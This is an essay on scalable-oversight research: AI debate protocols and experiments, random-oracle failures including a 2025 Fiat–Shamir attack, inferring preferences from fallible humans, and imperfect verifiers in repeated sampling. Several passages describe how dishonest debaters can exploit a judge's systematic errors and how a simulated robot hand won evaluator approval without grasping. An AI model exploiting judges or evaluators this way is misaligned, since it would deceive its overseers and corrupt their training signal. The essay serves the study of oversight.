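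Under this rule, Bob wins if neither he nor Alice can find the flaw. When one of 1,000 steps is false and he doesn't know which, he gives each a 0.1% chance of being false. Alice also has to guess, so she will almost certainly pick a true step. Bob's estimate for that step is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so her reward is tiny.

Unfortunately, Bob can say the same about a sound argument. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest prover a win only if her argument is *stable*. Roughly, this means that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing, where ρ (rho) is a modest number. A majority vote among studies can meet this condition. If two thirds of the studies support a drug, a quarter of those supporting studies must be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps does not meet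 the condition. If exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be that step, every step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000.

Splitting the chain into halves reduces ρ to 2 at each split, but the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With ten levels this is 1/2,048, which is no better than the odds of finding the flaw by guessing. The protocol offers an advantage only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

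When stability is missing, the protocol at least fails in a safer way. A good enough estimator can still beat a dishonest prover, but the protocol rejects some correct arguments. In the terms used earlier for judges, it gives up true positives to keep false positives low.

It is less clear whether anyone can obtain that estimator. The proof shows that a suitable one exists and isn't much larger than the prover, but it does so by describing a training procedure that nobody could run, because every step requires the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. This is only an upper limit, and ordinary training may well find a smaller estimator.

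The guarantee about what training would produce also has demanding conditions. On nearly every question, the prover must be able to answer all its own subclaims, and the argument must be stable. With ρ = 4 and three levels, guaranteeing that the prover will be right more than 75% of the time allows each condition to fail on only about 1 question in 5,000. The original theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The error doesn't count against the corrected result, but it suggests that the guarantee depends heavily on exactly how stability is defined.

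### Human judgement as an oracle

Both protocols treat human judgement as an oracle, and this idealisation has proved the hardest to remove. The 2023 paper illustrates its protocol with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate. Whatever the raters say counts as correct. The theorem therefore guarantees at most that a short debate reaches the same verdict as very long human reflection would. If people consistently misjudge some kind of study, the debate will reproduce their mistake.

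A dishonest debater can also exploit an imperfect judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000, independently from step to step. If the opponent challenges a random step of a sound argument, the judge is wrong in 0.1% of debates. But a sound argument of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one step that the judge would reject. An opponent who has learned the judge's weaknesses will challenge that step, so the judge will be wrong in 63% of debates over such arguments. Debate trains its participants to win, which gives them an incentive to learn these weaknesses.

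The 2023 protocol allows for random variation in the judge's answers, but only if the argument satisfies a *Lipschitz condition*: a small change in the probabilities of the judge's answers can change the probability of the final verdict by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is smaller than roughly the square root of the number of steps. In a chain where every step must hold, K can be about as large as the number of steps.

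Even the best case is expensive. With K = 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one objection. "Constant" means only that the figure doesn't grow with the length of the task. (A machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a more careful analysis would probably bring the number down.)

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed oracles that answer some questions wrongly as an open problem, and in the later paper they still hope for protocols that reduce the effect of systematic human error. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, gives a partial solution for a different arrangement. It objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and proves that a human can verify a single model's work if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong. This is progress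 on fallible judges, but only for robust arguments, which the 1,000-step chain is not, because one wrong answer is enough to break it.

### Experiments that give one side the right answer

Experiments use real debaters and real judges, but in many of them the researchers still rely on an oracle to set up the debate. They take a question with a known answer, pair the correct answer with a wrong one, and assign one to each debater. The judge isn't told which is correct. But using the answer key guarantees that one of the two answers is correct and that a capable debater is defending it, which nobody can guarantee in real use. This is an answer leak, though a subtler one than using a label to decide when to stop.

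The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), which the debaters had read and the judges had not. The debaters argued over three rounds and could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. For comparison, the judges also heard from a single *consultant*, who argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. In the results below, the debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and each argument they gave was chosen as the most persuasive of 16 candidates.

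| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | not tested |

Guessing would score 50%, so debate clearly helped. The comparison with consultancy is harder to interpret, because the design makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores exactly 50%. If the consultant could choose which answer to defend, and understood the story as well as the model in the last row, the same judge would score about 92%, well above the language-model judge's score with debate.

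Assigning positions still makes sense, because people want debate to protect against models that argue for falsehoods, and a consultant who sincerely tries to be right wouldn't test that. Khan and colleagues also found that as they selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Debate therefore withstood a mild form of optimisation pressure, but the selection strengthened both debaters, one of whom always argued for the truth.

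The program that checked quotations was a second oracle, which is attainable in this setting because it only has to find a string of words in a text. Khan and colleagues expect that without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Irving and colleagues made the same point in 2018, writing that debate works only if the evidence revealed to the judge cannot be a lie. Many of a more capable model's claims would have no source text to check them against.

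*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared assigning models a side with letting them argue the side they would have chosen. The study used nine tasks with 128 questions each, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as debater and consultant, and four judges of equal or lower ability. With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every task. Debate did much less well when compared with a judge answering the question alone. Where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped all but the weakest judge. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where everyone had the same information, it helped one of the two most relevant judges slightly and made no statistically significant difference for the other.

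To estimate what would happen if the model chose its side, Kenton and colleagues reused the same transcripts, keeping only those in which the model happened to be defending the answer it would have given itself. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Debate no longer had an advantage in overall accuracy. On the questions with a text, judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. On the rest, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

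However, the judge's overall accuracy is the wrong measure for training. Judges were about equally convinced by a consultant whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept a right answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers regardless of correctness, and in debate accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the model is right 88% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 80% with the consultant and 76% with debate. But the consultant is rewarded equally often for right and wrong answers, so training on those verdicts would not teach it to be correct. Debate rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, and it also gives higher accuracy once the model is right less than 80% of the time.

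I therefore think the chosen-side results are better evidence for debate than the assigned-side ones, even though debate scores worse in them. They still contain part of the leak, because the opponent received whichever answer the first model rejected, and with only two options, that answer is correct whenever the first model is wrong. On an open question, the opponent would have to find the right answer, or at least the flaw in the first model's answer, without that help. Kenton and colleagues suggest a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer.

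More recent evidence is also mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that experiments must record what judges believed before the debate, because otherwise debate will seem to have helped judges who already knew the answer. In one of its analyses, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in everyday use a person usually decides whether to accept one model's answer, as in consultancy. The fair comparison in that situation is with a consultant that picks its own side, and the case for adding an opponent then depends on the answers the model gets wrong.

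### What the theory still supports

With unlimited debaters and a perfect judge, debate can settle questions far harder than the judge could settle alone. If the debaters are limited, the proofs still cover arguments that a model can write out and check in full, as well as some longer arguments that a few errors wouldn't overturn. This range is useful and could include a good deal of empirical science, where conclusions rest on many pieces of evidence. Mathematics mostly falls outside the second group because one bad step ruins a proof, but a program can check the steps instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. Nobody knows how many important questions would fit either category.

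If the judge also makes systematic errors, I don't think the proofs support much beyond the claim that debate can save human attention. The result for robust computations is the most promising exception, and it concerns a single model rather than a debate.

Training is the remaining gap, since all of these guarantees assume debaters that already play well. In theory, developers using prover-estimator debate can tell whether training has worked from the prover's average reward, without an answer key, because a prover that is often wrong cannot keep that reward above a known threshold. But this holds only if the estimator is close to the best possible. A dishonest prover could earn the same high reward against a poorly trained estimator, and developers couldn't distinguish the two cases from the reward alone. Khan and Kenton and their colleagues couldn't test this, because they prompted existing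 models to debate and did not train them on the judges' verdicts.

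## Components that cannot be built: random functions and a known model of human error

The debate proofs assume components that nobody has built, and mostly leave open whether anyone could build them. Cryptographers have answered that question for one of their own oracles, a perfectly random function. They often prove a scheme secure by assuming such a function, but in 1998 three cryptographers proved that some of these schemes are insecure with every function a computer can run.

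### The random oracle model

A hash function is a short program that turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The output looks random, but anyone who runs the program on the same input gets the same string. Digital signatures and many other schemes depend on hash functions, but proving anything about an output that only looks random is hard.

The *random oracle model* replaces a scheme's hash function with a truly random one. The random function acts like a trusted party who flips 256 coins for each new input, records the result, and repeats it whenever that input is submitted again. Anyone, including an attacker, can consult this party. A designer proves that the scheme is secure in this setting, then swaps in a real hash function such as SHA-3. The proof is an oracle test, and the real hash function is the attainable component.

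Better engineering can't remove the main difference between a random function and a real hash function. A table of a random function's outputs for all 256-bit inputs would have 2²⁵⁶ entries, about 10⁷⁷, and almost certainly couldn't be written in a much shorter form. A real hash function's code fits in a few kilobytes, and the attacker has it.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, used this difference to construct signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with any real hash function. A simplified example with one hash function, SHA-3, shows the idea. Suppose a signing program has an extra rule that makes it output its secret key if the hash of a message equals the SHA-3 output for that message. With a random function, each message has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of triggering the rule, so the rule does no harm. If the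 program uses SHA-3 as its hash function, every message triggers the rule and reveals the key.

A designer could avoid this trap by choosing a different hash function. To prevent this, the full construction treats the message itself as a program. The signer runs the program with the program's own text as input and reveals the key if the output equals the hash of that text. In the model, where the hash is a random function, the two match only by luck. With a real hash function, the attacker sends the function's own code, and the match is certain. The attack works even for hash functions invented after the designer fixed the scheme.

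Running an unknown program could take the signer too long, so in the final version the attacker attaches a short proof that the program gives the required result. The signer only has to check the proof.

A designer could add such a rule to practically any scheme without weakening it in the model, so a good scheme and its sabotaged copy both pass. This is an extreme case of an oracle test that unworkable ideas also pass.

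### The defence, and an attack from 2025

Nobody would deliberately write a signer that gives away its key. Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and made no claim about schemes in the literature. They disagreed about what the result meant, so they published three separate conclusions.

Canetti considered the random oracle model a bad abstraction. An ordinary security proof shows how to turn any successful attack into a solution to some well-studied hard problem. A proof in the random oracle model does not show this for the real scheme, so someone could break the scheme without making progress on the hard problem. Goldreich thought the model might serve as a sanity check for discarding schemes that fail in it, but advised against publishing such proofs while people misread them.

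Halevi defended the practice. A proof in the model excludes every attack that would also work against a random function, and these are usually the easier attacks to find. He would rather base standards on schemes with such proofs than on schemes without them, provided nobody treats the proof as the final step. He also argued that the longer these schemes survived without a published attack, the less likely it was that they only appeared secure.

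Practitioners mostly kept using the model. In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green says they dismissed the counterexamples because the protocols' strange features were obvious. Designers who left such features out seemed safe.

Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov weakened that defence in 2025 with an attack on a widely used technique called Fiat–Shamir. The technique starts from an interactive proof, in which a prover claims that a program gives a certain output. The prover first commits to the data behind the claim. A verifier then sends a random challenge, which a cheating prover almost certainly can't answer. In 1986 Fiat and Shamir replaced the verifier's random choice with a hash of the prover's commitment, usually along with other details of the claim. Anyone can then check the proof later, which suits blockchains, where thousands of computers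 may need to check it. A cheating prover can't adjust the commitment to suit the challenge, because any adjustment produces a new challenge.

Green explains the attack in *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* with an invented proof system that has one weakness. A cheat can answer the challenge if it happens to equal the program's true output. With a random 256-bit challenge, this practically never happens. Even a cheat who can try 2⁵⁰ commitments against a fixed weak challenge succeeds with probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁶.

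But a cheat who can choose the program can make its true output match the challenge. He writes a program that uses its own copy of the hash function to compute the challenge that Fiat–Shamir will produce. He can finish the code and choose its inputs before computing the hash, so he never has to change them afterwards. A rule in the program stops it from ever outputting "BANANAS", but the cheat claims that it did. Because the true output equals the challenge, he can answer, and the verifier accepts a claim that is false for every possible input.

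The 2025 attack breaks the Fiat–Shamir version of a proof system that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2015, not one invented for the attack. They had hinted that combining their system with Fiat–Shamir would be a problem, but nobody had shown one. Newer systems reuse some features of the 2015 system.

This removes part of the defence, because the 1998 schemes were deliberately designed to fail, whereas here the proof system is a serious design and only the program is strange. Leaving odd features out of the proof system is no longer enough. Programs that contain the hash function also have ordinary uses. In a recursive proof, one proof certifies that a computer has correctly checked another, so the program has to include the hash function used in that check. The random oracle model can't represent such a program, since a random function has no code to include.

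Experts disagree about the practical danger. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the new situation "still highly contrived" and doesn't expect it to lead to real-world attacks. The cryptographer Eylon Yogev told Quanta Magazine that he thought someone could easily use the attack to steal money. Halevi's argument still holds for attacks that ignore the hash function's code, but it gives no reason to think that attacks using the code will stay confined to artificial schemes.

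### What a person's choices leave open

Alignment researchers would also like a perfect model of human error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer from a person's behaviour how much each action in each situation is worth to that person. People make mistakes, so the method also needs a model of how their choices depart from what they want. A researcher can test the method on simulated people whose mistakes she programmed, and give it an exact description of those mistakes. If the method recovers the right values, she may conclude that all that remains is to study real people until their mistakes are equally well understood.

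Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to separate their preferences from their errors. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. Suppose a café offers Ann tea or coffee every morning and she always takes tea. At least three different pairs of reward function and planner fit her behaviour.

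| How Ann chooses | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What a helpful machine should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes what she values more | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes what she values less | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Takes tea regardless of value | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three predict that she will take tea tomorrow. Watching her in other situations doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what Ann would do in every situation. The same construction works for any behaviour. If a planner p turns the rewards R into Ann's behaviour, then a planner that does the opposite of p turns −R into the same behaviour. Every reward function fits, since some planner turns it into what Ann does.

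Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less troublesome ambiguities. Doubling all of Ann's values, for example, doesn't change what she would want a machine to bring. If she were perfectly rational, watching her in enough different environments would resolve most of the rest. But when her rationality is unknown, the resulting ambiguity can change what the machine should bring, and watching her in more environments doesn't resolve it.

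A machine that has to act anyway can lose a great deal. Suppose the value of each drink can be anything from −1 to 1. Always bringing tea loses Ann 2 points, the largest possible loss, if tea is really worth −1 and coffee 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1 point, and no policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show more generally that for any policy, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the largest possible loss.

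People normally reject explanations that look silly, like those in the second and third rows of the table, by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Reversing the signs of the planner and the rewards takes only a few extra characters, so a woman who hates tea and always picks what she hates is about as simple as one who likes tea. The description in which Ann just does what she does is also close to the shortest possible. It needs little more than a list of her behaviour, and no complete explanation can be much shorter, because running it produces the behaviour.

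They also conjecture that the correct description is longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to include the details of human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct description is the shortest. But the problem of signs arises in any reasonable language, whether or not the conjecture is true.

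### Assumptions in place of data

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation alone, called *normative assumptions*. A very weak one is enough to infer Ann's preference. If she usually takes the drink she values more, and isn't indifferent, then she prefers tea. Asking her also requires an assumption, because her answer is another piece of behaviour, and the machine has to assume that she is trying to answer truthfully. Few people would object to either assumption.

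Other cases are harder, such as when someone who says she wants to quit smoking lights a cigarette. She may be making a mistake or showing what she really prefers, and because her behaviour fits both, the machine's answer depends on the normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. So a normative assumption can't simply be a record of what everybody already believes.

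Even a good assumption leaves details for researchers to measure, and small errors in them can matter. A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually but not always choose better options. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If two options differ in value by d, a person takes the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), and an observer can calculate d from p as d = ln(p/(1 − p)).

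Suppose this model is right except that 1% of the time the person isn't paying attention and picks at random. This makes almost no difference for mild preferences. Someone who takes tea 60% of the time when attentive will take it 59.9% of the time overall, and the inferred difference in value falls from 0.405 to 0.401. But if a person with a nut allergy takes the safe meal 99.99% of the time when attentive, she takes it about 99.5% of the time overall, and the inferred difference falls from 9.2 to 5.3. Even an unlimited aversion to nuts would come out at about 5.3. So a model that is wrong about one choice in a hundred can be arbitrarily wrong about strong preferences, which often matter most for safety, even when it is accurate about weak ones.

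Consistent biases mislead a method that expects human errors to be random noise. Suppose a woman declines to pay $20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If she weighs that risk correctly, she values avoiding her own death at less than $2 million. If she treats it as one in a million, her choice shows only that the figure is below $20 million. Her estimate of the risk is off by nine in a million, but the inferred limit is off by a factor of ten. A machine that uses the $2 million limit would expose her to a 1% risk of death to save her $20,000. Observing more choices of this kind would only make the machine more confident in that limit.

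### Modelling what an evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies a more limited version of the problem, in which a person rates an AI system's behaviour but misunderstands what happened. It describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and they approved because it looked like a grasp. A method given an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs could treat their approval as approval of grasping, rather than of what the hand actually did.

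The method treats a rating as a sum over features of the behaviour, where each feature's value to the evaluator is multiplied by how strongly she believes it is present. Suppose an evaluator cares whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it scratches the table. She gives 3 points to a clip where she believes she sees a grasp and no scratch, and 1 point to a clip where she believes she sees both. A grasp is then worth 3 points and a scratch −2. If the hand in the first clip actually missed the ball and scratched the table, the method can score that behaviour at −2, even though she gave it 3.

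This requires that the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If no clip makes her believe that the table is scratched, the method can't learn from her ratings how much she minds scratches. If she always believes that grasps and scratches occur together, it can learn only how much she values the two together. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears when combinations of the beliefs she forms cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

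That result still requires knowing her beliefs and the features she cares about, and nobody has a list of those features. Lang and Forré therefore relax the assumption. A substitute can replace the true model if it meets the condition on varied beliefs and can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. They call this second property *covering* the true model. They suggest building a substitute from the internal features of a large AI model, provided that some linear formula translates those features into the evaluator's own in a way that fits her beliefs.

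Covering is a much more realistic target than an exact copy of someone's mind, but it still requires normative assumptions. The theory assumes that the evaluator rates behaviour higher when she believes it contains more of what she values. Without this assumption, the same ratings could come from an evaluator with the opposite values who rated everything backwards. The assumption is easy to accept for paid raters, who have no reason to rate backwards. Checking that a particular AI model covers a real person's beliefs is harder, and the proposal for doing so is only preliminary.

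### Agreement between ideal agents

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that its agents, both human and artificial, are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and send each other honest messages. Its theorem shows what remains difficult even under these assumptions, and that difficulty also applies to less ideal agents.

The setting has N agents and M objectives, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents begin with different beliefs about which state they are in and exchange messages to narrow the differences. They have agreed when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method of reaching agreement needs at least a constant times

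M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. More intelligence or computing power can't reduce this number.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable". The formula alone supports this only if the number of objectives is enormous. For one person, one AI system, a tolerance of 0.01 and ten objectives, the formula gives about 270 bits, ignoring the constant. For a million objectives, it gives 27 million bits, or about 3 megabytes. The number of bits becomes overwhelming if people need a separate objective for every state of the world, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe them.

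A stricter bound grows with the number of states, D. It applies to agents who first work out a shared set of starting beliefs by a particular procedure, and whose messages can each shift the evidence by only a limited factor. These agents need at least a constant times M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. With ten objectives (M = 10), two agents (N = 2) and ν = 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10³⁰ bits, more than anyone could send. This is a worst case for one class of methods, and agents who use structure in the task might need far fewer bits.

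Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible in principle, and gives an algorithm that needs at most about M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷/(ε² × δ²) messages. With ten objectives (M), two agents (N), and ε and δ both at 0.01, the second term alone is about 13 trillion. Nayebi doesn't present the algorithm as a practical method.

Agents with limited computing power also tend to miss rare states in which something goes badly wrong, because they learn about states by sampling. A state with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 random samples. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a short list of values and checking the situations most important for safety, instead of trying to cover all situations evenly.

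### Impossible, undetermined or expensive

When nobody can build the component that an oracle stands for, the reason may be that it is logically impossible, that data can't show what it should be, or just that it costs too much. These obstacles call for different responses.

It is logically impossible for a public program to replace a random function in every scheme, so more money or cleverer programmers won't help. But a designer can ask which property of the random function the proof needs. Canetti and colleagues describe a construction by Kobbi Nissim that supplies one such property. Suppose a scheme is safe as long as attackers can't find an input whose output is forbidden. Suppose also that at most half of the possible outputs are forbidden for each input, and that the designer knows in advance which ones. The designer publishes a list of 356 random strings of 256 bits, and the function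 returns the first one that isn't forbidden for the given input. The chance that all 356 are forbidden for even one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The list takes about 11 kilobytes, and the function is far from random, but it is good enough for this scheme. Cryptographers have since found functions that make Fiat–Shamir secure for some specific protocols, although Green doubts that this extends to proofs about arbitrary programs.

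A model of human error is different because a correct one may well exist, but behaviour can't identify it. A model with the wrong values can predict everything a person does, so testing its predictions won't expose the mistake. Researchers have to state their normative assumptions, get people to agree to them, and check how much the inferred values change under other reasonable assumptions. If the values change a lot, researchers have to settle the disagreement over assumptions before they collect more data. Lie detectors have a similar problem when people disagree about what counts as deception.

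Estimates are useful when the only obstacle to building a component is the resources it needs. Nayebi's agents can always agree, and developers can reduce the resources required by choosing fewer objectives or a narrower task. The estimator in prover-estimator debate is another example, since the proof shows that a suitable one exists but puts only a very high limit on its size. "Only engineering remains" is the right kind of claim about such components, but it is incomplete without an estimate of how much engineering. Ten objectives are a finite problem over either a thousand states or 2¹⁰⁰ states, but the problem is worth attempting only with a thousand.

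## Repeated sampling with a verifier: what a small error rate does to the ceiling

A method that works with a perfect oracle can work much less well when engineers replace the oracle with an almost perfect component, such as a verifier with a small error rate. A *verifier* accepts or rejects answers, as a set of tests does for a computer program. In *generate-and-check*, a model produces answers until the verifier accepts one, and the user receives that answer.

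If the verifier never makes a mistake, the method can fail only by running out of attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.01, this is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99.99% after 1,000. A cheap model could then match an expensive one by making more attempts.

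Brown and colleagues gave this hope some support in 2024. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) recounts their finding that *coverage*, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right, kept growing as N increased by several orders of magnitude in maths, programming and formal proofs. But coverage is an oracle result, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. On a set of competition maths problems, coverage for a small Llama model reached 98%, while the model's most common answer was right only about 43% of the time, so a perfect verifier would add about 55 points.

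### Why more attempts stop helping

Let T be the verifier's true positive rate and F its false positive rate. A single attempt yields an accepted right answer with probability pT and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)F. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and only 2% of wrong ones, so T = 1 and F = 0.02. If the model is right on half its attempts, about 98% of accepted answers are right, but on a harder problem where it is right on 1% of attempts, that share falls to about 34%. In 10,000 attempts at the harder problem, the model produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts all the right answers and 198 of the wrong ones.

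This formula doesn't include N, so more attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something but don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. The table shows the harder problem, with p = 0.01. If the verifier accepts nothing, the user gets no answer.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer, perfect verifier | Right answer, F = 0.02 | Wrong answer, F = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
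| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 33.6% | 66.4% |

With ten attempts, the imperfect verifier finds almost as many right answers as the perfect one. Iyengar proves that, in general, success with few attempts stays close to what a perfect verifier would give, and the ceiling appears only with many attempts. A researcher who compares the two verifiers in a small trial and counts only right answers could easily conclude that the difference doesn't matter.

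The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by T/F, which is 50 in this example. Even odds become 50 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 50 to 99. For 90% of accepted answers to be right at p = 0.01, T/F would have to be 891, so a verifier that accepts every right answer could accept no more than about one wrong answer in 890. A verifier that is excellent for easy problems can therefore be useless for the hard ones people usually want help with.

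Rejecting right answers does much less damage than accepting wrong ones, because the model can try again. Consider a stricter verifier that accepts only half of right answers but just 0.1% of wrong ones. On the harder problem, 83% of the answers it accepts are right, but the model needs more attempts to get one accepted. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that the average number of attempts before acceptance is one divided by the chance that a single attempt passes. The average is about 167 attempts for the strict verifier, 100 for a perfect one and only 34 for the lenient one. The lenient verifier finishes sooner because accepting a wrong answer also ends the search.

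Youden's index, a common summary of a verifier's quality, is T − F. It gives the lenient verifier 0.98 and the strict one 0.499, which is the wrong order for this problem. Mukherjee and colleagues combine the index with the acceptance rate, and their result reduces to the ceiling above when the search can move arbitrarily far from the model's usual outputs.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

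Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The verifier was the few unit tests that come with each task, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. To find out which accepted programs were correct, the researchers ran them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

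A typical false positive came from a task that asks for only the positive numbers in a list. The program converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could bring these models up to GPT-4o's level. The extended tests may miss some errors, in which case the true ceilings are lower. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

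The formula predicts some of this, because a lower p means a lower share of right answers among those accepted, even when F is the same for every model. But Iyengar found that F was higher for more capable models, meaning that the tests accepted a larger share of their wrong programs, which works against the effect of p. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong programs pass. About 71% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 95% of the strong model's, even though the strong model's mistakes are harder to catch. So a false positive rate measured on one model may underestimate the rate for its successor, which is a form of distribution shift.

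Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a user should allow if a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program, nothing for no answer, and a penalty of 0 to 8 points for an accepted program that was wrong. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even though making an attempt lost no points. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. For some models, the share of wrong answers rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers couldn't explain why these models differed.

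Extra attempts do harm because they change the mix of problems that get answered, even though the chance that an accepted answer is right stays the same for any one problem. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with T = 1 and F = 0.02 as before. After one attempt, nearly all the accepted answers are to easy problems, and about 5.5% of all accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited attempts, the verifier eventually accepts an answer to every problem, and about 34% are wrong. With a penalty of 4, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right, which here requires p to be above 7.4%. After the first few attempts, most of the problems without an accepted answer have a lower p than that.

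This experiment could detect the problem only because it used different tests for choosing programs and for grading them. If it had used the original HumanEval tests for both, every accepted program would have counted as correct, and the measured ceiling would have been 100%. Using the same tests for both therefore makes an imperfect verifier look like an oracle. Training a model on accepted answers calls for the same caution, because the false positives go into the training data.

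The verifier in this study was also better than many users could expect to have, because people wrote the tests and the tests rejected no correct programs. In practice a model often has to write the tests, and Stroebl and colleagues left open how much worse the results would be in that case.

### Measuring the verifier before spending on attempts

If the ceiling depends on T and F, it makes sense to measure them first. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, starts with a small labelled pilot that records whether each answer is right and what the verifier decided. It uses these records to estimate how difficulty varies between problems and how often the verifier errs. It then chooses which models to use, how many answers to draw and how many times to check each one. On new problems from seven benchmarks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the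 comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

Forecasts based only on averages would have been poor. The small Llama model solved the maths problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage after ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model tended to fail on the same problems, which limited how much it helped.

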